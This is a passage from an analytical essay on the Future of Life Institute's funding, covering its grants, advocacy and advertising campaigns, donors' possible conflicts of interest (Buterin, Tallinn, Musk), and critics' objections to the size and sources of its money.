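The largest policy grant, $1.5 million, went to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which tries to shape policy and promotes research. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) gives a higher figure, $1.85 million. The other $350,000 may have come from a donor-advised fund or been granted in a different year.

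The Future of Life Institute gave $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, which scientists founded in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb. The institute's *2024 Grants* describes an 18-month project on how AI could affect nuclear deterrence, bioengineering, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity. The project was meant to inform policy, so it could influence legislators without lobbying.

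Technical research received only 6 percent of the 2024 total, a surprisingly small share for an organization that made its name with research grants. The tax return probably understates FLI's support for this research. FLI has offered fellowships in technical AI safety since 2021, and other organizations seem to have paid research groups such as FAR AI on its recommendation.

FLI has put more into media. It gave the Improve the News Foundation $3.25 million in 2021, $2.95 million in 2022 and $2.1 million in 2023, a total of $8.3 million, for "truth-finding tools" and work on the "informational ecosystem." The foundation is one of the related organizations that Lightcone reported in 2022, so this money stayed among organizations connected to FLI. Tarbell is a separate program that pays established journalists to report on harms from AI and on the lobbying that shapes AI policy. FLI's tax return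 combines Tarbell's money with that of the four other projects in the table's first row, so Tarbell's share isn't clear.

The biodiversity grants are the least related to AI. FLI gave $1.11 million in 2022 to launch Wise Ancestors, a conservation group whose board includes Aguirre, and gave it another $169,000 in 2024.

### Who received the 2025 money

Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* describes the eight grants it lists as a selection of those the institute made that year. IASEAI again received the largest known amount, $1.95 million (Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2026). The Foresight Institute, which promotes hopeful visions of future technology, received $485,000 (Future of Life Institute, *Foresight Institute*, 2026).

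Two other grants went to organizations not usually associated with AI safety. Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) lists $550,000 for "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI," a project at a research group that studies marriage and parenting. Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) lists $487,000 for reporting on the dangers of AI and the relationship between technology companies and governments.

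The other four recipients were:

- CARMA, which does research on AI risk and campaigns on its findings
- HITRECORD, which makes film and television projects
- the Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European AI policy
- Organized Intelligence, a faith-based project in Utah

The four grants with known amounts add up to $3.47 million, or 13 percent of what FLI gave away in 2025. FLI also had a program of up to $5 million for public engagement. Its *New $4 million grants program!* announced another of $4 million on AI and the concentration of power. Even if FLI had paid out both programs in full during 2025, they and the four grants would come to $12.5 million, less than half of what it gave away that year. FLI's tax return for 2025, which was due by mid-November 2026 at the latest, has to name most of the remaining US recipients.

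### Grants to organize the public

The $5 million program is the clearest case of FLI using grants to put pressure on legislators. FLI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* argues that many people already worry about AI but are not organized, so lawmakers underestimate their concern and "do not feel sufficient pressure to take action," especially when technology companies are lobbying them. FLI said it would favor applicants who employed professional organizers, and its examples of suitable projects included large protests and social media campaigns.

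The winning projects included work with trade unions in Germany and Greece, a coalition in Sacramento to fight "Big Tech's dominance," and a parents' group that wanted new laws and changes in company policy. One recipient wanted to win acceptance for an international moratorium on building larger AI systems, and another planned to find out how Buddhists could contribute to AI safety. FLI has also paid for projects by Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Jews, which it describes in its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*.

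FLI's argument depends on people having real worries about AI before the organizers arrive. If they do, the grants help them say what they already think, as unions and churches have long done. If the worry is shallow, professional organizers could make it look much stronger than it is. FLI cites polls as evidence that the worry is real, but a poll can't show how many people would have written to a legislator or joined a protest without paid help.

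The program's rules also say that FLI may pay through "one of its donor advised funds." This confirms that it has more than one.

FLI also pays people who make videos, podcasts and newsletters. Granted AI, a grants database, describes FLI's Digital Media Accelerator as a fund for creators who can explain the risks of advanced AI to their own audiences, including on YouTube and TikTok. FLI's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) lists $250,000 to encourage storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media.

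### Following one grant to a bill

Encode is a youth organization that campaigns on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) lists a 2024 grant of $250,000 for the organization's general support.

That year Encode was a partner in FLI's Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, along with Control AI and the National Organization for Women. The coalition wanted to make everyone who helps produce or spread a deepfake legally liable for it. According to FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), the campaign was also "instrumental" in supporting SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Encode was one of the official sponsors of the bill, which the legislature passed but the governor vetoed.

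FLI built a coalition around deepfakes, a harm that almost everyone recognizes. The coalition then helped with SB 1047, a bill about different dangers that many people doubt.

Showing that FLI's money made a difference is much harder. General support can pay for rent as easily as for a campaign, and FLI has not said when in 2024 it made the payment, so the money may have arrived too late to help with SB 1047. Encode might also have sponsored the bill without the grant. A budget showing that Encode depended on FLI would be evidence that the grant mattered, as would a statement from Encode that it would otherwise have had to drop the work. FLI helped fund Encode, which supported the bill, but there is no good evidence that the grant paid for that work.

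FLI also worked on SB 1047 itself, which it says was its main focus in the United States in 2024. Its federal lobbying reports would not cover this work because SB 1047 was a state bill.

### The grant FLI withdrew

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. In a statement on the EA Forum, Tegmark said that FLI had at first liked the foundation's proposal for a media project, but rejected it in November 2022 after looking into the applicant. The rejection came before Expo first asked about the offer, on December 15. FLI never paid the foundation anything.

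Tegmark pointed out that the Swedish government had given Nya Dagbladet $30,000 in 2021. This is a weak defense, since another funder's poor judgment doesn't excuse FLI's. FLI's real mistake was to encourage the applicant before finding out who it was. Tegmark largely accepted this, saying that FLI regretted not understanding the foundation's history sooner and would improve its procedures.

He also confirmed that his brother had published articles in the newspaper, though he said it had never paid him. A charity should check such a connection before it makes an offer, even though the connection does not show that the brother had anything to do with the application.

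Some signs suggest that FLI has become more careful. ProPublica's list of its best-paid staff includes a grants manager for 2023 but not for 2022, although she may have earned too little to appear before. In the $5 million program, outside experts reviewed the proposals, and FLI paid for only one year at a time. It also planned to check whether foreign recipients were legally equivalent to a US charity. That check might not have stopped the Swedish grant unless someone had also read the newspaper, because according to Tegmark the Swedish government had certified the foundation as charitable.

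### Statements and advertising

FLI's public campaigns became much larger in 2025 and 2026. The Statement on Superintelligence, in October 2025, drew support from people who agree on very little else, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. In a poll released with it, 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, while 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible.

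The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed in March 2026. Its principles cover human control of AI, concentration of power, the protection of human experience, personal liberty and the responsibility of AI companies. Its backers included the American Federation of Teachers, which is a large teachers' union, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the left-wing Progressive Democrats of America. By September it had more than a million signatures, compared with the roughly 33,000 that Longterm Wiki gives for the 2023 pause letter. FLI also held a one-day assembly in Washington to build on the declaration, and says more than 650 people attended.

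The statement and the declaration may have cost little, since famous signatories attract free press coverage, but the actual costs are not clear.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements about AI. The Institute reported that 83 percent agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77 percent agreed that companies must not use emotional attachment to exploit children. The margin of error for a sample of that size is only about three percentage points. The bigger problem is that few people would say they want humanity to lose control. A legislator can't tell from this agreement how much voters care about the principle, or whether they would accept slower progress in medicine to uphold it.

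Other research suggests that the public has different priorities from FLI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. They ranked job losses and the effect on human relationships higher.

FLI's Protect What's Human campaign began in February 2026. Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that it could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. According to Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site, FLI was spending $1.2 million of this in the state on television, streaming and online advertisements about protecting relationships, values and jobs. That is about 11 cents per resident.

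Cardinal & Pine reported that the campaign aimed to convince state lawmakers that they were running out of time to regulate AI. If FLI spends the full $8 million in one year, that will be eight times the most the expenditure test lets it spend on lobbying without paying a tax, and 32 times the limit for grassroots lobbying. The campaign can stay within the law because a call for "commonsense safety standards" does not name a bill.

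Most states, including all five of these, held US Senate elections in November 2026, so the overlap is only weak evidence that FLI chose them because of the elections. A charity may also advertise during an election year as long as it does not take sides between candidates.

Because the advertisements started in only five states, a pollster could have tested their effect fairly easily by comparing changes in opinion there with changes in similar states where they did not run. Without such a comparison, FLI's budget does not show whether the advertisements persuaded people.

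### Are the funded voices independent?

A legislator might hear the same warning about AI from a parents' group, a trade union, a family research institute and an investigative reporter. If FLI paid all four, their agreement is weaker evidence of widespread concern than it would be if they were independent. How much weaker depends on whether they would have given the same warning without the money.

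In 2024, for example, FLI asked what it called an "independent panel" of experts to assess the safety practices of six AI companies for its AI Safety Index. The panel found serious failings at all of them. FLI's 2024 annual report quotes one panelist, Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. FLI gave $365,000 that year for work with the center. The panel may have been independent of the companies, but at least one member had a financial connection to FLI. Russell had been warning about advanced AI for about a decade by then, so the grant can't explain his views, but readers of the index should know about it.

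The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, has a similar connection to FLI. He founded HITRECORD, which received FLI money in 2025. He too may well have held his opinions before the grant.

FLI's best reply is the range of people on its side. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing." A grant-maker probably could not have bought their support. But this does not fully address the criticism, which is mostly about the smaller organizations that FLI pays, and few legislators know who funds them.

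FLI says it has no editorial control over the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's project. That protects the reporters from interference in individual stories, but FLI still has influence through the choice of subject, since its money ensures that a team will spend its time on threats from AI. FLI also lists influencing policy and regulation among the project's goals. Many newsrooms accept grants on similar terms from foundations with strong opinions, and a lot of expensive reporting would not happen without that money.

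FLI also publishes the names of many of its grantees, often with the amounts, which is more than the law requires for grants paid by someone else. But it discloses them late. It did not publish its pages on the 2025 grants to the Institute for Family Studies and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism until July 17, 2026, more than six months after the year ended. By then the Pro-Human AI Declaration was four months old and the advertising campaign had been running since February. Grantees could solve most of this problem by mentioning FLI's support whenever they testify or publish on AI, so legislators would not have to look for it.

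## Objections to where the money came from

Buterin had no obvious financial interest in AI regulation, attached no conditions to his gift and has no vote at the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's tie to Jaan Tallinn is harder to defend. Tallinn is one of its five directors and was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he helps decide FLI's position on rules that could make him much richer or poorer.

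People who object to the source of a charity's money may worry that the giver will profit from the policy, that the giver controls the charity, or that somebody did wrong to get the money. Each worry needs different evidence:

| Objection | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The giver gains | The giver owns something that the policy would make more valuable, and the charity favors the versions of the policy that do so |
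| The giver steers | Conditions on the gift, a vote or veto, or a change of position after the giver asked for one |
| The money is tainted | Theft, fraud or some other wrong in how the giver or the charity got it |

A donor can have one of these problems without the others. A coal company that funded a campaign against nuclear power would gain from it even if the company never spoke to the campaigners. A lottery winner could dictate a charity's decisions without profiting from them.

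### What Buterin stood to gain

Buterin made his fortune in ether, and it is hard to see how limits on powerful AI would raise its price. A link as indirect as the chance that investors might move from AI shares to cryptocurrency would count against almost any donor with money outside the AI industry. He may also own AI shares, which private investors don't have to disclose, but those would probably lose value under a ban on superintelligence.

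The gift would have been an odd way to buy a policy, since Buterin expected FLI to get at most $25 million from it. He did receive some credit, including a fellowship program in his name.

The Future of Life Institute also has no large cryptocurrency holdings of its own to protect. Its accounts show digital assets of $28,400 at the end of 2022 and $25,031 a year later.

### Whether Buterin steers FLI

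FLI calls the gift "unconditional" and reported no donor restrictions at the end of 2021. Both facts are needed to show that FLI could spend the money as it liked. In US accounting, a gift is conditional if the charity has to meet some requirement to earn it and the donor can otherwise keep the money or take it back. A donor can still restrict an unconditional gift to one purpose, such as research on nuclear war.

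Informal influence is harder to rule out, because a charity that hopes for a second gift may try to please the donor. FLI had some reason to hope for one, since Buterin gave away tokens with a paper value of nearly $2 billion that May. But it already had enough money for many years of work, and Buterin had no yearly gift that he could threaten to stop. His public break with FLI in 2026 is further evidence against such influence, because a donor who controlled FLI in private would have had less need to criticize it in public.

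Buterin influenced AI policy by choosing to give to FLI. He shared its fear that AI could end humanity, and his donation made it much richer. But every donor chooses causes this way, and his choice matters more only because the sum was so large.

### Memecoin buyers' losses

The roughly $500 million that FLI received came from people who bought SHIB. The coin pays no profits, so, ignoring fees, every dollar one trader takes out came from another trader. Because FLI paid nothing for its tokens, everyone else who has traded SHIB must together have put in about $500 million more than they took out, and they have only tokens in return.

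The people who bought SHIB from FLI did not necessarily lose money. SHIB reached its highest price in October 2021, so anyone who bought early that summer could have sold at a large profit to a later buyer, who then took the loss.

*Can Nonprofits Accept Money from Crooks?*, a discussion on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, distinguishes stolen money from money made through other wrongdoing, and treats flattering a bad donor as a separate problem. Theft is easy to dismiss here, because Shiba Inu's makers sent Buterin the tokens freely and the people who bought them from FLI chose to pay the market price.

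In a discussion in Sapir, a journal of Jewish ideas, Rabbi David Wolpe argues that a charity should give back stolen money if it can. If it can't, for example because the money came from shady financial trades, he thinks the answer may depend on the charity, and that one that saves lives shouldn't have to return the money. Even for someone who considers memecoin trading shady, a refund would be hard to arrange, because the people who bought FLI's coins were mostly anonymous and returning the money to Buterin wouldn't help them. When FTX collapsed, by contrast, its customers were identifiable and had a legal claim to their deposits. Wolpe's exception won't persuade FLI's critics, though, because one thing they dispute is whether FLI saves lives.

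Barsky, who writes about ethics for social workers, describes two ways to think about tainted gifts. One compares the results of accepting and refusing. If FLI had refused the tokens, Buterin would probably have destroyed them or given them to someone else. Destroying them would have helped existing holders by making the coin scarcer, but people would have kept buying it. By this standard, accepting the tokens did little harm.

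The other approach starts from duties, so an act can be wrong even if refusing would change nothing. This is the more serious challenge to FLI. If it is wrong to sell a memecoin to amateurs who hope to get rich, then FLI did wrong when it sold about half a billion dollars' worth, regardless of Buterin's character.

I find a state lottery the closest comparison.

Many governments fund good causes with lotteries. Players lose money on average, but most people accept this because the players choose to take part. Someone who objects to lottery money can consistently object to FLI's memecoin money too. Buterin and FLI did not deceive the memecoin buyers, though lotteries publish their odds, which memecoins do not have.

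Flattery is a smaller problem, but FLI handled it badly. Prospect's *Should charities accept money from ethically dubious donors?* (2019) discusses BP's gifts to the National Portrait Gallery in London, where one concern is that an oil company gains goodwill from a respected institution. In July 2021, FLI thanked "the Shiba Inu community" for its generosity when it could have thanked Buterin alone, which gave a speculative coin free publicity. If FLI still had tokens to sell, it also had an interest in the coin's price.

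### Tallinn and Anthropic

Tallinn feared AI long before he invested in Anthropic. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) traces his fear to a four-hour conversation in 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Tallinn then put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, hoping to "displace money that doesn't care" about safety. He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, which Google later bought.

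In 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. According to the EA Forum, other investors included Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

That investment may now be very valuable. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion a week after its shares began trading in November. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, a news report from before the listing, included Tallinn among the early investors who could profit, so he probably still held shares. The size of his stake is not public, but even 0.1 percent of the company would be worth $1.6 billion, about three times what FLI got for Buterin's tokens.

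FLI's proposals could move the value of those shares in either direction:

| Proposal | How it could hurt Anthropic's shareholders | How it could help them |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, 2023 | Delays new models | Gives Anthropic time to catch up with OpenAI |
| Ban on superintelligence | Rules out what could be the most valuable product | Ends an expensive race while existing products stay on sale |
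| Compulsory safety tests | Add cost and delay | Cost small rivals relatively more |
| Limits on open-source models | Little direct harm, since Anthropic sells access to closed models | Weaken free competitors |
| Criminal liability for executives | May slow releases | Little obvious benefit |

The ban would probably do the most damage, because investors who value a company at $1.6 trillion presumably expect it to sell far more capable models than today's. The limits on open-source models fit the self-interest theory best.

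Tallinn has publicly favored measures that would hurt his investment. He told Semafor that he was disappointed Anthropic had not signed the pause letter, and that governments should cap the computing power used to train new models. He called Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, but was not sure that anyone should be doing such dangerous work.

A cynic could reply that Tallinn would lose little money by supporting a ban that will never pass. Suppose FLI's campaign adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a ban that would cut the value of his shares by 80 percent, and 30 points to the chance of testing rules that would raise it by 3 percent. His expected loss from the ban is 0.8 percent and his expected gain from the testing rules is 0.9 percent, which leaves him with a small net gain. These numbers are invented, and different ones would easily reverse the result, but they show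 that his support for a ban doesn't by itself rule out a financial motive. His history is better evidence against one, since he held these views for twelve years before Anthropic existed.

Apart from the profit, Tallinn can also be criticized for helping to start another competitor in a race he considers dangerous. He worried about this himself at the time, and he told Semafor that his strategy had failed. His defenders can argue that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere and that his profits pay for safety work.

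Tallinn has a say at FLI that Buterin lacks. The Future of Life Institute says that Tallinn takes part in decisions as a director and that "no other donor past or present influences FLI's positions," which implies that Tallinn does. His past support seems modest compared with Buterin's. FLI's entry on the EA Forum lists $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant program that distributes much of his giving.

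### What the conflict policy covers

FLI replies that Tallinn follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as every other director. The board adopted the current version, *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), on February 24, 2024, about a month before Buterin's gift became news.

Under the policy, a director with a potential conflict of interest must tell the board and then leave while the others decide whether the conflict is real. If they decide it is, the director also stays out of the final discussion and vote. The remaining directors then consider whether the transaction serves FLI and is fair, and whether FLI could reasonably get a better deal.

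This works well when FLI is hiring a director's company, but less well when the board is deciding whether to support compulsory tests for AI models, because there is no deal to judge. The policy does forbid directors to use their positions for personal benefit in any decision, and its definition of a potential conflict covers a financial interest that might influence someone's judgment. On a natural reading, Tallinn should disclose his Anthropic shares before such a discussion, but it is less clear that he has to leave the room.

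The policy exempts "tenuous or remote" benefits, such as owning a mutual fund with a little stock in the company concerned. An investor who holds a stake from leading the company's first funding round has a much more direct interest.

Directors also sign a yearly form listing organizations in which they have a role or a share, but only those that have a relationship with FLI. Since FLI takes no money from Anthropic, a director could reasonably leave Anthropic off the form. FLI's refusal of AI companies' money therefore makes the form less likely to reveal a director's AI investments.

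Tallinn is subject to the same conflict-of-interest rules as other board members, which counters the charge that he gets special treatment. But outsiders can't tell from the rules whether he has ever sat out a vote. The policy requires the board's minutes to record disclosed conflicts and what the board decided about them, so FLI could easily publish a short yearly summary.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy took a stricter approach. Tallinn did not take a seat on Anthropic's board and argued for Muehlhauser to join it instead. Muehlhauser later resigned because he saw a conflict with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. As a director, he had legal duties to the company that an ordinary shareholder like Tallinn does not have, but Tallinn has more money at stake.

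The policy is lenient about charities that share directors or staff. A joint project with another organization where a director holds a post is not automatically a conflict of interest, and FLI's board may let another organization set a shared employee's pay after checking that the organization has proper procedures. The pay rule may apply to Tegmark, whose 2024 salary came from a related organization.

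### Musk and the pause letter

Musk gave FLI $10 million eight years before its 2023 pause letter, so he can't have been paying for that letter. FLI also wanted something quite different at the time. Its *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites*, written soon after the gift, said that the goal of FLI's movement was "not to slow down AI research" but to keep it beneficial.

Elon Musk had something to gain from the pause letter by the time he signed it. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, on March 9, 2023, thirteen days before the letter's date. The pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so xAI could have spent six months building up to that level while OpenAI waited. A company that is far behind benefits if the leader's advantage shrinks by six months, even if that is too short for other countries to catch up, as Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about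 FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) argues.

There is no good evidence that Musk arranged this. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and called the idea that he was trying to slow competitors "hilarious." According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), its staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, and the other signatories learned about it only when FLI asked them to sign. This is FLI's own account, and Musk did have a way to make his views known, since an archived Wikipedia article from March 2022 lists him as an FLI adviser.

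Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, has since become one of those that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) most wants to restrain. A ban on superintelligence would apply to it as much as to its rivals, and FLI lists it among the companies whose donations it refuses.

### Who benefits from fear of AI?

Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google and co-wrote a paper that the pause letter cited, made the best-known accusation of this kind. In March 2023 she told Reuters that the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI," and that ignoring existing harms was a privilege some people didn't have. Reuters also reported that she and her co-authors later accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype."

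Mitchell did not tell Reuters which supporters would benefit or how. Readers probably thought of Musk, since the story at first called his foundation FLI's primary donor and only later "a major" one. Supporters could benefit in at least two ways. Warnings about godlike machines may make AI companies look more valuable, which would help Tallinn. But AI has advanced so far beyond GPT-4 since 2023 that such warnings now look less like hype, and investors have plenty of other evidence of what AI can do. Alternatively, a focus on future systems may protect today's products from regulation. FLI replies that it has also supported rules for present harms, including US action against misleading claims about AI and a proposed European law on liability.

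Mitchell's own employer, Hugging Face, distributes open AI models, and limits on those models could hurt its business. This doesn't make her wrong, but disqualifying everyone with a financial interest would leave very few people to discuss AI policy.

Some critics object more to the donors' beliefs than to their investments. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* connects the letter's supporters with longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority, and names Musk and the investor Peter Thiel among longtermism's champions. A person can reject longtermism and still accept that its believers are sincere, in which case they get the policy they want but don't profit from it.

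OpenAI has made the financial accusation more directly. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas in its legal fight with Musk, and that OpenAI suggested the nonprofits were connected to him. The founder of Encode, which has received FLI money, said in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that any suggestion Encode had other motives was false.

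OpenAI has an obvious interest in discrediting its critics, but it is fair to ask whether those critics' backers own shares in its competitors. At least one FLI director has invested in a competitor. That finding doesn't extend to Buterin, and it falls far short of showing that rich technologists share a plan to profit from fear. Much of the industry seems to think that regulation would cost it money. The Decoder reported that tech investors and AI firms had put more than $100 million, over twice what FLI spent in 2025, into Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI rules.

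FLI's refusal of money from AI companies and governments answers the charge that a company or a state is paying it to hold back rivals. The refusal doesn't cover what FLI's reserves are invested in. Most of Lightcone's money was in publicly traded securities at the end of 2022, and an ordinary US stock fund would include Microsoft, Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia. Lightcone's investments then grew by tens of millions of dollars during an AI boom. If Lightcone owns such shares, FLI is campaigning against its own financial interest, which is to its credit, but it is also funded partly by the profits of companies whose donations it would refuse. Lightcone could settle the question by publishing a list of its investments.

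## Objections to how much money there is

Most of the people who have attacked FLI's money since 2024 object to what it pays for at least as much as to the amount. A serious objection to the amount alone is that a fortune shouldn't buy anyone a much larger say over the law than other citizens have. Political theorists have made this objection more carefully than FLI's critics have. It counts against FLI, but far more heavily against the companies FLI wants to restrain. Meta spent about 73 times as much lobbying Washington in 2025 as FLI seems to have paid its lobbyists there.

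### What the critics said

In November 2025, David Sacks claimed that donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI, and he called their gifts "propaganda money." *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that his evidence was polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

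The gap between the two countries can't support Sacks's conclusion, because they differ in their press, politics and recent experience of technology, and the poll didn't measure who had seen a donor-funded campaign. If the donors had shaped public opinion, Americans should also share the donors' fears. But Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses instead. The Seismic Foundation found that existential risk ranks lowest among the public's concerns, which fits Adelstein's view better than Sacks's.

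Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research Sacks was using, makes a narrower claim. She told Fortune that the "inflated ecosystem" of groups warning about AI is top-down rather than grassroots. In a post on X, which the bookmark collection *Test Information Space* reproduces, she pointed out that the public data behind two earlier estimates of the field's funding, $500 million and $883 million, left out FLI's $665 million. She raised the estimates to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

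She was right to add the gift, and its absence from those data shows how easily people missed it. But she used its paper value. With the roughly $500 million that FLI actually received, the totals are about $1.0 billion and $1.4 billion. Both totals still count money given, much of which FLI has not spent. From 2023 through 2025, FLI spent about $73 million, excluding its 2023 transfer to Lightcone. That spending is 11 percent of the headline figure.

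The complaint became much louder in September 2026, after Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon resigned with a widely read warning about AI. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from accounts attacking people who warn about AI. Some posts accused these people of running a bought-and-paid-for campaign to help left-wing causes or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston concedes that many of the accused groups are well funded and deserve skepticism, but argues that the same is true of their accusers, who included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the political fund Leading the Future. Because he searched for this kind of attack, his sample can't show how common it was. Some of the busiest accounts had no known industry ties.

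Other critics object to FLI's beliefs or policies and care little about how much money it has. InfluenceWatch cites the philosopher Émile Torres, who accuses FLI of wanting to use AI to re-engineer humanity and settle space, and says it differs from AI's boosters mainly in its alarm about what could go wrong. The scientists who oppose its limits on open-source models say those limits would protect large companies.

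| Critic | Complaint | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Donors' money turned Americans against AI | Amount and policy |
| Weiss-Blatt | A few donors made a movement look bigger than it is | Amount and giver, with some concern about secrecy |
| Accounts in Johnston's sample | The warnings are paid for and serve hidden interests | Giver and secrecy |
| Torres | FLI shares a dangerous vision of the future | Beliefs and policy |
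| Scientists cited by InfluenceWatch | Limits on open models would protect large companies | Policy |

FLI's public replies mostly address the worry that a donor controls it. An earlier version of its *Finances* page, for example, said Buterin's gift "helps to guarantee our independence." That doesn't answer critics who think FLI itself has too much power.

Ben Cumming's point that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders agree about AI is more relevant. If people across the political spectrum already hold a view, spending money to promote it distorts the debate less. FLI says it makes public engagement grants because legislators hear too little from worried citizens. That is a direct answer to the objection that FLI has too much money, though FLI did not offer it as a defense of its fortune.

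Adelstein told Roytburg that some wealthy people's belief in a risk "isn't an argument against it." He is right, but someone can think the danger of AI is real and still object to billionaires having so much say in what to do about it.

### Telling the objections apart

A reader can find out what a critic objects to by imagining the gift with one feature changed at a time and asking whether the critic would still object.

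| Imagined change | If the complaint disappears, it was mostly about |
|---|---|
| The same sum from a donor with no stake in AI | The giver |
| A small sum from Buterin | The amount |
| The same sum for a cause the critic shares | The policy |

Buterin has almost no financial stake in AI rules, since they have no obvious effect on the price of ether. Critics complained anyway. Some may have wrongly assumed that he stood to gain, but the rest would object about as much to a donor with even less at stake.

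The second change also has a rough real-life counterpart. Buterin's 2021 gift to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group with much the same fears as FLI, was worth about $4 million at the price GiveWell got for its share. It never caused a comparable argument. This suggests that the amount matters, but it isn't a clean test, because the smaller gift paid for research and FLI's paid partly for lobbying. Similarly, few people objected to FLI's funding in 2020, when it had about $2 million, but it had also not yet asked anyone to pause AI.

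The third change is the most revealing because Andreessen Horowitz helps fund Leading the Future, so it can't consistently object to large private sums in AI politics. Any real objection it has must be to FLI's proposals or to something particular about FLI's donors. The test is just as awkward for FLI's supporters. Anyone comfortable with $500 million for a campaign against superintelligence should ask how they would feel about an equally sincere donor giving the same sum to a campaign to abolish AI safety rules.

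One objection that has little to do with the institute's money is the fear that regulation will help large AI companies. If a government required a license for each new model, and getting one cost $5 million, a start-up that spends $20 million a year would need a quarter of its budget for a license, while a company that spends $10 billion would need 0.05 percent. The start-up may give up, leaving the large company with one fewer competitor. Developers of open models have a further difficulty, because they can't check who is using a model or withdraw it once people have downloaded it.

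A regulator can reduce the first problem by applying the rules only to the largest models, as the EU does with its heaviest duties. The second is harder to fix, and someone who thinks open models are dangerous may not want to fix it. The argument would be just as strong if FLI had $2 million. A bigger budget only makes the policy more likely to pass, which matters to people who already think it's bad.

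### The argument from political equality

The size objection doesn't depend on FLI being wrong about AI or on anyone having bad motives. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Money buys access to legislators.
2. Access shapes the law.
3. Citizens of a democracy should have roughly equal influence over the law.
4. So a group should not have much more influence than others because someone gave it a fortune.

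The first two premises are claims about how politics works, which researchers can test. The third is a moral claim, and it is too strong as stated. Geoffrey Hinton has far more influence over AI policy than most people do, and few would call that unfair, because legislators listen to him for what he knows. The philosopher John Rawls had a better version, which was that people with similar talent and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy, whatever their wealth or social class.

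FLI does badly by this standard. A researcher as able and determined as Max Tegmark who studied biased hiring software could write papers and ask for meetings. But without a gift of cryptocurrency like FLI's, she couldn't hire two lobbying firms, advertise in five states and give away $26.7 million in a year.

In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich argues that a large foundation is an exercise of power by the rich. A company that ignores its customers loses sales and a politician who ignores voters can lose office, but a foundation has neither customers nor voters. It can also operate with little transparency, and the tax system subsidizes it. Much of this describes FLI and Lightcone well, although FLI is not legally a private foundation. The subsidy is less clear. Their investments grow largely untaxed, but it is not publicly known whether Buterin claimed a US tax deduction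 for his gift.

Reich thinks foundations can justify their existence in a democracy through what he calls discovery, so he does not conclude that they should be abolished. Companies want profits soon and politicians want results before the next election, so neither is good at long, risky experiments. A foundation can pay for those, and the public can then decide whether to adopt what works.

FLI fitted this defense very well in its early years, when it paid for research on a remote-sounding danger that few governments would fund. The defense is weaker for television advertisements, which are meant to win a debate, not to find anything out. It also depends on the public being able to tell whether an experiment has worked. The chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* notes that some of the movement's concerns may be borne out only in the future, so nobody can study them yet.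 It also attributes part of the movement's rise to its close relationship with major donors.

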